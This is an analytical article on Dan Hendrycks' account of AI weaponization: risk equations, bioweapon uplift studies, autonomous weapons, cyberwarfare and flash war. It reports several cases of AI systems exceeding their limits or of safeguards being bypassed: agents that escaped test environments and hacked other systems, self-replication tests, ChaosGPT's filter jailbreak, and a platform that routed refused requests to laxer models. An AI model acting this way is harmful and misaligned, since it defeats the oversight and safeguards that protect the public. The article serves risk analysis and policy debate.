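# Weaponization as a hazard in Dan Hendrycks' analysis of existential risk from AI

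## Weaponization in the 2022 framework, and how it was divided in 2023

In research on risks from artificial intelligence (AI), weaponization means building or repurposing AI for destruction. The AI may itself be the weapon, as when software flies an armed aircraft, or it may help people make one, as when a chemist uses a model to search for poisons. Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, counts weaponization among the developments that could contribute to existential risk. Existential risks are those that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential, for example through extinction or a permanent dictatorship.

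In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Hendrycks and Mazeika gave machine learning researchers a guide to judging whether their work makes existential catastrophes less likely. Many of its concepts come from safety engineering, which tries to keep chemical plants and other dangerous systems from failing. Weaponization is the first of the eight hazards it lists, but the entry is only two sentences in the main text and two paragraphs in an appendix.

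### The risk equation

A hazard, in the paper's vocabulary, is a source of danger with the potential to harm. Exposure is the extent to which people, property or systems come into contact with the hazard, and vulnerability is whatever makes them more susceptible to damage from it. Hendrycks and Mazeika combine these in an equation:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to Cope

"Hazard" here covers both how severe and how prevalent a danger is. The multiplication signs mean only that the terms interact. The paper's example for the first three terms is a chemical plant that might leak. The owner can switch to less dangerous chemicals (hazard), build far from towns (exposure) or give the workers protective clothing (vulnerability).

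The same reasoning applies to a group that uses an AI model to help it design and release a pathogen. The hazard is the pathogen's lethality and transmissibility, and the number of groups able to make one. Exposure depends on how many people meet a carrier, and vulnerability depends on their age, health and immunity. Ability to cope includes hospitals, vaccines and survivors' capacity to rebuild. In this case AI acts almost entirely on the hazard, by making the pathogen more dangerous or by enabling more people to make it. Defenders can work on any of the four factors, and some of that work, such as stockpiling vaccines, doesn't involve AI.

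### What the weaponization entry claims

The 2022 framework lists seven other hazards. Enfeeblement is the loss of human know-how as people delegate more to machines, and eroded epistemics is the decline of public reasoning under misinformation and machine persuasion. Proxy misspecification means giving an AI a measurable goal that only approximates what people want. Value lock-in is the entrenchment of one group's values, or of a bad equilibrium that nobody can leave. Emergent functionality refers to unplanned abilities that appear in a model. The last two, deception and power-seeking behaviour, are things a capable AI might do because they help it reach its goals. Weaponization stands out because it can cause harm even when an AI works exactly as its user intends.

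Hendrycks and Mazeika begin the appendix entry with five precedents. AI systems had beaten humans in simulated aerial combat and had found new chemical weapons. Researchers were developing automated cyberattacks, military leaders had discussed giving AI decisive control over nuclear silos, and superpowers had declined to sign agreements banning autonomous weapons. Only the first two are things an AI had already done, and none of the five is a case of mass harm. They make a trend toward weaponization plausible, but they are not evidence of how much harm it would cause.

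The appendix wrongly attributes the chemical weapons in one precedent to AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. The study it cites was about drug-discovery software, as the main text correctly says. An earlier version of Hendrycks and Mazeika's paper makes the same mistake. The precedent still holds once the error is corrected.

According to the entry, the nation with the most intelligent AI could gain a strategic advantage, so other nations may find it hard not to build increasingly powerful weaponized systems of their own. Every government might prefer a world without such weapons and still refuse to be the only one without them. The strength of this pressure depends on how large the advantage would be and how long it would last, and the entry includes no estimate of either.

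Hendrycks and Mazeika write that "only one irrational or malevolent actor is sufficient" to cause harm on a massive scale, as with nuclear and biological weapons, so their argument about rogue actors doesn't depend on rivalry between states. The argument is stronger when more people have access. Suppose each person who can use a dangerous tool has a one-in-a-thousand chance of using it for mass harm, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is about 1 percent with ten people and about 63 percent with a thousand. These figures are invented and show only why access matters so much to the argument. The example holds only if the tool really gives one person the means of mass destruction, which is the claim that most needs evidence.

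Theft widens access further. Hendrycks and Mazeika write that stealing and spreading a powerful AI "could just be a matter of copy and pasting", which is not true of a warhead. Hendrycks had gone further in the Alignment Newsletter, where he commented on *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 paper he wrote with three other researchers, that the proliferation of advanced models may be worse than that of nuclear weapons. This is in some tension with the entry on value lock-in, which reports the view that the cost of computing power and data makes AI a centralizing force, available to fewer and fewer people. Both can be true, since training a leading model is expensive and copying the finished file is cheap. But a thief still needs hardware to run the copy, which is a real obstacle for a very large model.

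Hendrycks and Mazeika's boldest claim in the entry is that solving the alignment problem would not remove the danger. Rogue actors could still do significant harm with AI, they argue, even if the superpowers agreed to forgo destructive systems. Alignment research, as they define it, tries to rid models of hazardous goals, dishonesty and the tendency to seek power. A model free of all three could still assist a murderer, depending on whose wishes it serves. In a talk the following year, *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, Hendrycks (2023) described one sense of alignment as making a model disposed "to do whatever we want it to do". Alignment in that sense offers no protection when "we" are terrorists. A model with firm ethical dispositions of its own might refuse to help them, at least until somebody stole it and trained the refusals away. The claim is therefore sound if alignment means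 obedience, but less certain if it means something more ambitious.

The entry does not distinguish between AI as a weapon and AI as a means of making weapons. The paper does so elsewhere, listing incentives for "creating AI weapons or using AI to create weapons" among risks to society at large. The difference matters in practice. An autonomous aircraft is dangerous while its software is running, and it can malfunction or act faster than its commanders can follow. A nerve agent stays just as toxic after the model that proposed it is switched off, so any control on the AI has to work before the design gets out. Cyberattacks can belong to either category, because a model may write the malicious code for a human attacker or carry out the intrusion itself.

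### The lecture on existential hazards

Hendrycks also teaches the category in *Introduction to ML Safety*, a free online course from the Center for AI Safety for people with some knowledge of machine learning. The course's *Schedule* lists the risk equation under the third lecture and "Possible Existential Hazards" under the twentieth. Weaponization again comes first, followed by proxy gaming, treacherous turns, deceptive alignment, value lock-in and persuasive AI. The course's makers say that in this lecture they err on the side of including more failure modes, so a listed hazard is worth considering, but its inclusion doesn't indicate how likely it is.

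In *AI Safety*, the recording of Hendrycks's course, the lecture on existential hazards takes just under eight minutes out of eight and a half hours, while the next lecture, on AI and evolution, takes about fifty minutes. In *Building Safe AI*, its announcement of the recording, freeCodeCamp promises a discussion of "abstract existential hazards". The discussion probably is abstract, given how many hazards it covers in that time.

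One participant, an engineer from the oil and gas industry, complained in *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* that this part of the course lacked concrete threat models, meaning step-by-step accounts of how present systems could lead to an existential catastrophe. The engineer named weaponized AI as the course's most concrete example. Thomas Woodside, who helped create the course, replied that the section was still incomplete. However, the engineer's own notes, *Summary of ML Safety Course*, leave weaponization out of the existential hazards.

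### From limited harm to permanent harm

A concrete danger is not necessarily existential, since humanity would normally survive a nerve gas attack, or even a large war, and could rebuild. Hendrycks and Mazeika link such harms to permanent ones through the idea of an on-ramp, a development that need not be a catastrophe itself but makes worse ones more likely. In the main text, they write that the malicious repurposing of AI could be an on-ramp "to other x-risks", where "other" implies that weaponization already is one. But in the appendix they commit to very little, writing only that "some are concerned" that it may lead to "more dangerous outcomes".

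The weaponization entry describes two routes to catastrophe: an accident in an automated retaliation system could set off a major war, and a lone actor could cause harm on a massive scale. It does not explain why humanity would never recover from either. A longer route appears only when the entry is read together with the one on power-seeking. Competition drives states to build ever stronger weaponized AI, political leaders want the most powerful systems for the same reason, and a system that gains power without sharing human values escapes control. This route does include a reason the harm would be permanent, because according to the paper, people's ability to cope may be zero once they lose control of a strong AI. Weaponization contributes to the permanent harm only indirectly, by helping to bring about that loss of control.

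Hendrycks and Woodside have both described the danger in this indirect way. Hendrycks said in his 2023 talk that weaponized AIs "in combination with other things can get very existential". Woodside, in his replies to *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, imagined others stealing a responsible developer's models and using them irresponsibly, which he thought could contribute to a crisis of misaligned AI. To measure such an on-ramp, one would multiply the probability of weaponization by how much it raises the probability of an existential catastrophe above what it would otherwise be. Neither man gives a figure for either quantity, so the on-ramp argument gives a reason to look for a connection but doesn't show how strong it is.

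Samuel Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* describes more of the steps between human misuse of AI and existential catastrophe. It follows three routes, through war, a stable worldwide totalitarian regime, and "decay", a gradual rise in society's fragility. Martin rates war as high in severity and moderate in plausibility, partly because new weapons could make a conflict more destructive than a nuclear one. He rates totalitarianism as moderate to high in severity but low in plausibility. Decay is the most plausible and the least severe, and he sees no obvious path from it to existential catastrophe except through the spread of dangerous weapons technology, which could leave the world permanently vulnerable. He also separates outcomes that are existential in themselves from risk factors that raise the odds of such outcomes, a distinction that the term "on-ramp" tends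 to blur. His ratings rest on intuition, as he says, so they are more useful for identifying routes to catastrophe than for estimating how likely each one is.

The risk equation is of little help in judging severity. Hendrycks and Mazeika reason that existential catastrophes are permanent by definition, so ability to cope falls to zero and the risk becomes "limitlessly great". Because the equation divides by ability to cope, the risk grows without bound for every existential hazard, whether an engineered plague, a runaway AI or an asteroid. Weighting each risk by its probability, as they suggest for adding risks up, does not help to compare them, because an unbounded risk multiplied by any probability above zero is still unbounded. Setting ability to cope to zero also needs to be justified. Hendrycks and Mazeika offer at least a reason for doing so in the case of loss of control. But the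 ability to cope with a chemical weapon attack is plainly above zero, and calling the attack existential would assume the point in dispute.

In their defense, they call the equation "notional", so it was never meant for calculation, and they label the eight hazards speculative. They also don't claim that catastrophe is likely, and some of the estimates they cite for existential risk from AI over the next century were single-digit percentages. But those figures cover AI as a whole, and one of the two works behind them is Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, so they provide almost no information about the risk from weapons.

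The paper also contains a better tool for ranking, the "nines of reliability". If p is the probability that no catastrophe happens, the number of nines is k = −log₁₀(1 − p). A danger with a 1 percent chance of ending civilization in a given century leaves two nines, and one with a 0.1 percent chance leaves three. If such catastrophes strike at random at a constant rate, the extra nine lengthens civilization's expected lifetime tenfold, from roughly 10,000 years to 100,000. The engineer's preferred formula in *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, probability times severity, gives much the same ranking, because truly existential events are roughly equal in severity and differ mainly in probability. Neither method can supply the probability for weaponization.

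### The division of 2023

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, dropped weaponization as a separate category and divided its contents among three of four new ones. The paper was written for a wide audience and sorts risks by cause. Malicious use, in which individuals or groups set out to do harm, is intentional. The AI race, in which competition pushes states or companies to deploy unsafe AI or cede control to it, is an environmental or structural risk. Organizational risks are accidental and arise from the complexity of AI systems and of the organizations that build them. Rogue AIs, which are systems that escape human control, are a risk internal to the technology.

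| Matter in the 2022 entry | Place in the 2023 scheme |
|---|---|
| AI that finds chemical weapons | Malicious use, alongside bioterrorism |
| The single rogue actor | Malicious use |
| AI in aerial combat, autonomous weapons | AI race |
| Automated cyberattacks | AI race, as cyberwarfare |
| Accidents in automated retaliation | AI race, as automated warfare |
| Strategic pressure on states | AI race |
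| Theft of AI systems | Organizational risks |

Malicious use also covered propaganda, which the 2022 list had placed under eroded epistemics, and surveillance and censorship, which it had placed under value lock-in. The category also included the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents. Hendrycks and colleagues dropped the word "on-ramp" but kept the idea that severe malicious use could destabilize society and so make other risks more likely. They also extended the argument about the single actor to include reckless actors. If many research groups can publish a model with dangerous biological abilities, the least cautious of them may decide the outcome for everyone.

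The change of title from existential to catastrophic risk lowers the severity a hazard must reach. A catastrophe can kill a great many people and still leave humanity able to recover, so much of what the 2022 framework called weaponization no longer has to qualify as an existential risk. Hendrycks and colleagues do make the stronger claim in places, for instance when they write that engineered pandemics could constitute an existential threat.

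Sorting by cause makes clear, as the 2022 entry did not, that a terrorist and a general can acquire similar technology for different reasons, and that what deters one may not deter the other. Some cases are still hard to classify. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* mentions state bioweapons programmes under malicious use, although rivalry between states may be what sustains them. A criminal who uses AI to attack a hospital's computers acts with malicious intent, but the paper discusses cyberwarfare under the AI race.

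## Biological and chemical weapons, and AI agents released to cause harm

Hendrycks and colleagues' gravest claim about malicious use concerns bioterrorism. They argue that engineered pandemics could threaten humanity's existence because AI will enable more people to make pathogens and help them design deadlier ones, and an infection will spread before anyone can mount a defence.

### More people able to make pathogens

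Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people already have the talent, training and access to technology needed to create new pathogens. They add that the cost of gene synthesis, or making DNA to order, halves about every 15 months. At that rate, it falls by a factor of 256 in ten years. They write that the chance of an engineered pandemic is "proportional to the number of people with the skills and access" to make a pathogen. If AI assistants increase that number by orders of magnitude, the risk grows in proportion.

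Let p be the chance that any one capable person causes such a pandemic in a given year, and N the number of capable people. If they act independently, the chance of at least one pandemic is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 1 in 10 million, an invented figure, then P is 0.3 percent a year when N is 30,000 and about 26 percent when N is 3 million. A hundredfold increase in people therefore multiplies the risk by more than 86, so the claim that risk grows in proportion to the number of people is nearly right as long as the risk is small.

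The formula uses the same p for newcomers as for today's experts, but p is the chance that a person tries multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds, and both may differ between the groups. Suppose newcomers try as often as experts but succeed only a hundredth as often, because a model can explain a procedure but can't carry it out for them. Then nearly 3 million newcomers only double the risk, to 0.6 percent. If they instead succeed as often as experts and try ten times as often, since years of scientific training may weed out people who want to kill, the risk is about 95 percent. The number of capable people is therefore of little use for estimating the risk without some idea of who the newcomers are and what obstacles they still face. There is hardly any evidence about how many would try, but researchers have begun to measure how much AI helps them succeed.

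### Deadlier designs

The second step relies on an experiment that Fabio Urbina and three colleagues described in 2022. They used a drug-design model that generates molecules and scores them, penalizing predicted toxicity. When they rewarded predicted toxicity instead, the model produced 40,000 candidate chemical weapons within six hours, including known warfare agents and new molecules with even higher predicted toxicity. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrongly credited this work to AlphaFold.

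Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, an article on the design of cancer drugs, the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect such a model, not how toxic the molecules are. Hendrycks and colleagues write that some of the molecules may be deadlier than any known chemical weapon, but this claim rests on software predictions. An attacker would still have to make the substance in quantity and spread it.

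They also suggest that similar methods could produce pathogens that are deadlier, more transmissible and harder to treat. This is a much larger step than it looks, because software can try to predict toxicity from the structure of one molecule, whereas transmissibility depends on a whole organism, its hosts and how those hosts behave. A pathogen could also do more harm, because it reproduces and can spread far beyond the place of release, while the harm from a chemical is limited by how much of it the attacker can make and deliver.

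### The attacker's advantage, and the distance to extinction

Hendrycks and colleagues use the omicron variant of COVID-19 to show how an infection can spread faster than people can defend against it. Within 100 days of its detection and sequencing, omicron had infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe. Lockdowns earlier in the pandemic had caused a global recession and still failed to prevent millions of deaths. This evidence gives good reason to think that an attacker could infect a large share of humanity, but weaker reason to think that the attacker could kill everyone, because survivors, isolated communities and people who change their behaviour all limit the damage.

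The paper's examples fall well short of extinction. Hendrycks and colleagues put the toll of the Black Death at 200 million, equivalent to four billion deaths today, which would leave about half of humanity alive. They also tell a fictional story in which an extremist group uses a leaked biological model to design a virus. The story ends with millions dead and doesn't reveal whether the virus is contained. They kept the story vague to avoid inspiring an attack.

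David Thorstad, a philosopher who criticizes high estimates of existential risk in his blog series *Exaggerating the Risks*, objects that writers on the subject offer too little evidence for the step from a terrible pandemic to an existential one. Caution about publishing details is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from checking that step. Even an unlikely step could matter, however. If one in a thousand such pandemics ended humanity, the invented 26 percent a year would mean a yearly extinction risk of 0.026 percent, or about 2.6 percent over a century. Nobody knows the yearly chance of such a pandemic or the chance that one would end humanity, and evidence about laboratory skill bears only on the first.

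### Whether AI can replace laboratory experience

Hendrycks and colleagues open their chapter on malicious use with Aum Shinrikyo, the religious cult whose 1995 nerve agent attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured 5,800. The cult hoped to bring about the end of the world, so the case shows that such motives exist. Critics who stress hands-on skill point out that Aum had money and trained scientists, yet its attempts at biological weapons caused no known deaths. They argue that it lacked tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to write down. If so, a chatbot's instructions might not have helped much.

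Early evidence supported the critics. In a 2024 study by the research organization RAND, teams playing attackers planned a biological attack on paper. Some teams had the internet and a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, while others had only the internet. The judges found no significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were. This result is now out of date, because the models tested were much weaker than today's and sometimes refused to answer.

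A year later, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virologists on Virology Capabilities Test questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Hendrycks helped to write the test, which consists of written questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes clear that the test does not directly measure whether a model is willing to help with something harmful, whether the user could carry out the model's advice, or how much the user's work would improve.

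Researchers call the last of these uplift, the improvement in what a person can do with AI compared with the tools they would otherwise have. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) measured it in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, using eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices were not getting the best results the models could produce.

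The advantage nearly disappeared in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading LLMs. The researchers gave no scientific instruction, and the models ran without their usual safety filters, so refusals by those filters cannot explain the result. Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent).

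Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The LLM group had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results after the fact, they estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Even the top of that range is far below the orders of magnitude in the 2023 argument. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. About one novice in fifteen in the internet group finished the core tasks without any AI, which is a little unsettling, though few terrorists would have eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory with all the materials at hand.

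Much of the failure in the trial began with bad advice, so the result does not prove that practical skill is the barrier. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, concentrating on a task with an early stage that required only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the LLM group as choosing the right materials. Only 12 of them finished the task, which suggested that the main problem was a lack of practical skill. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 had made choices that could have worked, so the success rate in the practical part may have been as high as 41 percent, rather than 21 percent.

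That higher figure is probably too high as an estimate for everyone, since people who chose well may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, the reanalysis matters for forecasting, because Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back. They also found that the 2025 models performed much worse on poorly written questions, which novices are likely to ask. A repeat of the trial with current models could well find more uplift.

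Results from the UK government's AI Security Institute support the same conclusion. Non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus when they used AI as when they used only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The institute also reported that novices with an LLM can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. However, the fivefold figure measures only planning, and Hong and colleagues' trial shows how much can go wrong when people carry out a plan.

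Biosecurity researchers also dispute how strong a barrier tacit knowledge ever was. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, distinguish routine manual skills, which a beginner can learn in days or weeks, from the ability to diagnose a new kind of failure, which takes years. They argue that the simplest forms of biological misuse need only the routine skills. Those skills are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022.

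If Jia and colleagues are right, inexperience does little to prevent biological attacks. But their argument also makes it harder to explain the rarity of such attacks by a lack of ability. Perhaps very few capable people want to carry one out, in which case the p in the formula is tiny and adding more capable people does less harm than one would fear. Or perhaps the remaining obstacles, such as the need for expert judgment and access to materials, are more serious than Jia and colleagues suppose. AI could make things worse under either explanation, but expert advice from a model would make a large difference only under the second.

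### Trained scientists and biological misuse

All these trials concern novices. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which working scientists used the company's Claude models for research that could also support biological weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm.

In the first case, an automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project, planned for a military research institute, aimed to make a virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days. The developer also set up the platform to send requests to more permissive models from other companies when Claude would refuse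 them.

The filters had mixed success elsewhere. They confined a second researcher, who was studying how a dangerous animal virus adapts to mammals, to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that most of the help they gave was clerical. In a third case, one of Anthropic's stronger models took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on how a family of viruses evades immunity. The filter allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The filters hardly interfered in the last two cases, which involved toxins. Anthropic had designed them to keep novices from making known weapons, not to judge the intentions of specialists working on new compounds.

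Anthropic says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat. It searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It withheld the names of people and institutions, so outsiders cannot easily check its reading of the cases. Andy Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, told The New York Times that only trusted researchers should have access to AI tools this capable in biology (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, 2026). But *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), a Japanese article from MIT Technology Review on AI-designed bioweapons, reports that quite a few scientists consider current safeguards sufficient.

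These cases do not fit the 2023 argument well. Hendrycks and colleagues expected the greater danger to come from terrorists and disturbed individuals, with AI increasing the number of people who can make pathogens. The scientists in Anthropic's cases were already trained, and some had access to suitable laboratories. AI does not add such people to the number who can make pathogens, but it may let them work faster or attempt harder projects. They are also not held back by the lack of tacit knowledge that limits novices. Nobody has published a laboratory trial of comparable size on experts, so how much AI helps them is unknown.

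### Agents released on purpose

Hendrycks and colleagues also consider people who would deliberately release AI agents, systems that pursue goals by taking actions on their own, to cause harm. Their example is ChaosGPT, an open-source project that appeared a month after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. Its maker got around the model's safety filters and instructed the agent to "destroy humanity," "establish global dominance" and "attain immortality." The agent collected research on nuclear weapons and posted tweets meant to influence people. It did no serious damage because it could not make workable long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread.

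The paper lists several motives for releasing a more capable version. Some people are malicious, and others may want revenge after automation destroys their livelihoods. Accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible and oppose restrictions on it, may welcome machines replacing humans. People who grow attached to AI companions may demand rights or autonomy for them.

The list groups people who want very different things. Hendrycks and colleagues note that sociopaths and psychopaths make up around 3 percent of the population, but very few of those people ever attempt mass murder. They quote Richard Sutton, a leading AI scientist, as saying that "succession to AI is inevitable". Someone can believe that and still oppose releasing a destructive agent, and many people who want faster AI development expect humans to benefit from it. A person who wants freedom for a chatbot companion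 wants society to treat it differently, and the companion would be dangerous only if it had dangerous abilities and goals. The list omits curiosity and the wish for attention, which could explain a project like ChaosGPT at least as well as malice does. It does support the more modest claim that a person can release a harmful agent without intending any harm.

The biggest change since 2023 is in the agents' abilities. In December 2026 Reuters, relaying a Bloomberg report, wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases in which AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Nobody released those agents maliciously. But agents can now at least break into computers without their developers' permission, so an agent built to cause harm would not need a human hacker to guide each step.

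It is harder to judge whether a released agent would survive. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes simplified tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself onto other computers, and Transformer describes fast progress on them. But success in these tests does not show that an agent could survive for long, because it would also have to keep finding computers powerful enough to run it while people tried to shut it down. An agent that depends on a company's servers stops working when the company cuts off access, so someone who wanted a released agent to last would more likely choose a stolen model or an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

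## Autonomous weapons, cyberwarfare and automated war

States can cause an AI catastrophe that none of them wants. In Hendrycks and colleagues' account of the military arms race, officials build dangerous systems to protect their countries, and the danger comes from how each side responds to the other. Autonomous weapons could make wars easier to start, AI-assisted cyberattacks could provoke them, and automated retaliation could make them impossible to stop in time.

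### Weapons that choose their own targets

A lethal autonomous weapon can identify, target and kill without human intervention. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that such weapons may be faster and more precise than soldiers, and don't think their existence is necessarily a catastrophe. Their main worry is that these weapons could make leaders more willing to go to war. Public support for a war tends to fall as casualties rise, and a leader who sends machines instead of soldiers has fewer deaths to justify. Remotely piloted drones already offer this advantage, but each needs an operator and a radio link that the enemy can jam. Autonomous weapons need neither, so an army could use far more of them.

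The long American drone campaigns in Pakistan and Yemen, where the United States was unwilling to send many troops, are probably better evidence for this claim than anything in the paper. But defenders can use machines too, and cheap defences make an invasion less attractive. Both sides in Ukraine use drones on an enormous scale and have still lost very large numbers of soldiers. States may also find it easier to forgive the loss of a machine. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump said he had called off a strike because killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

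One of the paper's examples of what the weapons can do is an AI agent's 5–0 victory over an experienced F-16 pilot in 2020, but the dogfights were virtual. The simulator also gave the agent its opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft has to work out from its sensors. In 2023 the US military let AI fly a modified F-16 in practice dogfights against a crewed one, with safety pilots on board, but it did not publish who won.

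Hendrycks and colleagues also write that fully autonomous drones were "likely first used" in Libya in March 2020, when a drone without human oversight "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating forces. The second quotation comes from a report by a United Nations panel of experts, which described drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any drone had chosen a target by itself or killed anybody, and the manufacturer said an operator must approve each attack. The Libyan case is therefore reasonable evidence that such a weapon existed, but not that anyone used it autonomously. The same doubt applies to the paper's other case, a drone swarm that Israel used in 2021, because AI can guide a swarm towards targets that people have chosen.

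Autonomous weapons were much more common by late 2026. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports their growing use, particularly of drones, in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and civil wars in Africa. The term covers a wide range of machines. With some drones, a person picks the target and software steers the last stretch after jamming cuts the link, so the drone navigates autonomously but a person still makes the decision to kill. Having software make that decision too may be a fairly small technical step, and outsiders would struggle to tell from the wreckage whether anyone had taken it.

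Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for thirteen years, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. At its review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres urged them to move towards negotiating binding rules. Russia delayed the opening with a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Mills' *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and Israel opposed one, and that the conference agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. This fits the race argument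 fairly well, since states with advanced weapons programmes have the most to lose from a ban.

### Cyberattacks and the wrong culprit

AI could help attackers find more flaws in software, run many attacks in parallel and cover their tracks. Hendrycks and colleagues are most concerned about attacks on machinery, in which hackers might overheat a component or lock a valve so that pressure builds up and causes an explosion. They cite a 2015 attack in which a Russian military unit broke into Ukraine's power grid and left more than 200,000 people without electricity for several hours.

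They write that attacks of this kind are acts of war "and thus elicit a full military response". The 2015 attack on Ukraine did not elicit one, and engineers restored the power the same day, partly by going to substations and closing the breakers by hand. An attack that cut off a large country's electricity for weeks in winter might well lead to war, but the 2015 case gives little idea of how likely that is.

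Attackers who can hide their identity have less reason to fear retaliation, and a victim might retaliate against the wrong country. To make that mistake, a government must be willing to strike before it knows who attacked it. Governments have often taken weeks or months to name a culprit in public, so mistaken retaliation is most plausible when war already seems close or when the response is automatic.

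Attackers who use AI can also leave evidence behind. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations. By Anthropic's estimate, the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work. The attackers were exposed because they used Anthropic's servers. Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own machines would avoid that risk.

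Hendrycks and colleagues leave open whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. The best recent test came in October 2026, with two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind some 70 percent of websites. The flaws could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer had seen the first signs of one flaw in 2024. The security team knew of no way to exploit it and could not agree on a fix, because every option risked breaking other software or creating new problems.

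On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif, which was using AI to help audit PHP, reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day. The developers spent the next ten weeks preparing a fix and coordinating its release, and large hosting companies received it before the public did. News leaked on 20 October, and the public patches followed a day later.

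The defenders had only a partial lead. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attempts to exploit the flaws began on 17 October, four days before the patches. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). By 26 October one laboratory's decoy servers and monitoring network had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests. Another researcher had seen 35 successful break-ins on decoys he deliberately made easy to attack. But there was still no public report of a successful attack on a real target, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

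Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, credits the coordinated release, but also luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. By December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether the alarm had been an overreaction. But the danger was real. The security firm Trail of Bits had built, and kept private, an attack that worked against standard server configurations, according to its chief executive.

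Two teams reported the same flaw on the same day, so attackers with similar models could probably have found it too. Fixing flaws is still much slower than finding them. At PHP, a person works on every patch, and since July the security team had also dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Many servers were still unpatched at the end of October. AI may favour defenders in the long run, because each flaw they remove from old software is gone permanently, but attackers benefit while flaws are found faster than they are fixed. Power stations and water systems could be exposed for longer than websites, because updating them is often slow and disruptive.

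On 23 October, Palo Alto Networks, another security firm, mistakenly linked an attack on a European government agency to the PHP flaws. It withdrew the statement two days later. The mistake was about how the attack was carried out, not who was behind it, but any government that acted on the first report would still have relied on bad information.

### False alarms at machine speed

Modern sensors produce more information than commanders can absorb, so armies use AI to process it. Combat then speeds up, and people who insist on reviewing each decision fall behind. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this pressure to make armies hand more decisions to AI, including decisions to retaliate. If several countries do so, one false alarm could start what they call a flash war, in which attacks and counterattacks happen too quickly for anyone to intervene. As evidence that governments are willing to automate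 retaliation, they cite MonsterMind, a secret American programme for blocking cyberattacks, which a leak revealed in 2014. But automatic counterattack was only a suggested future use.

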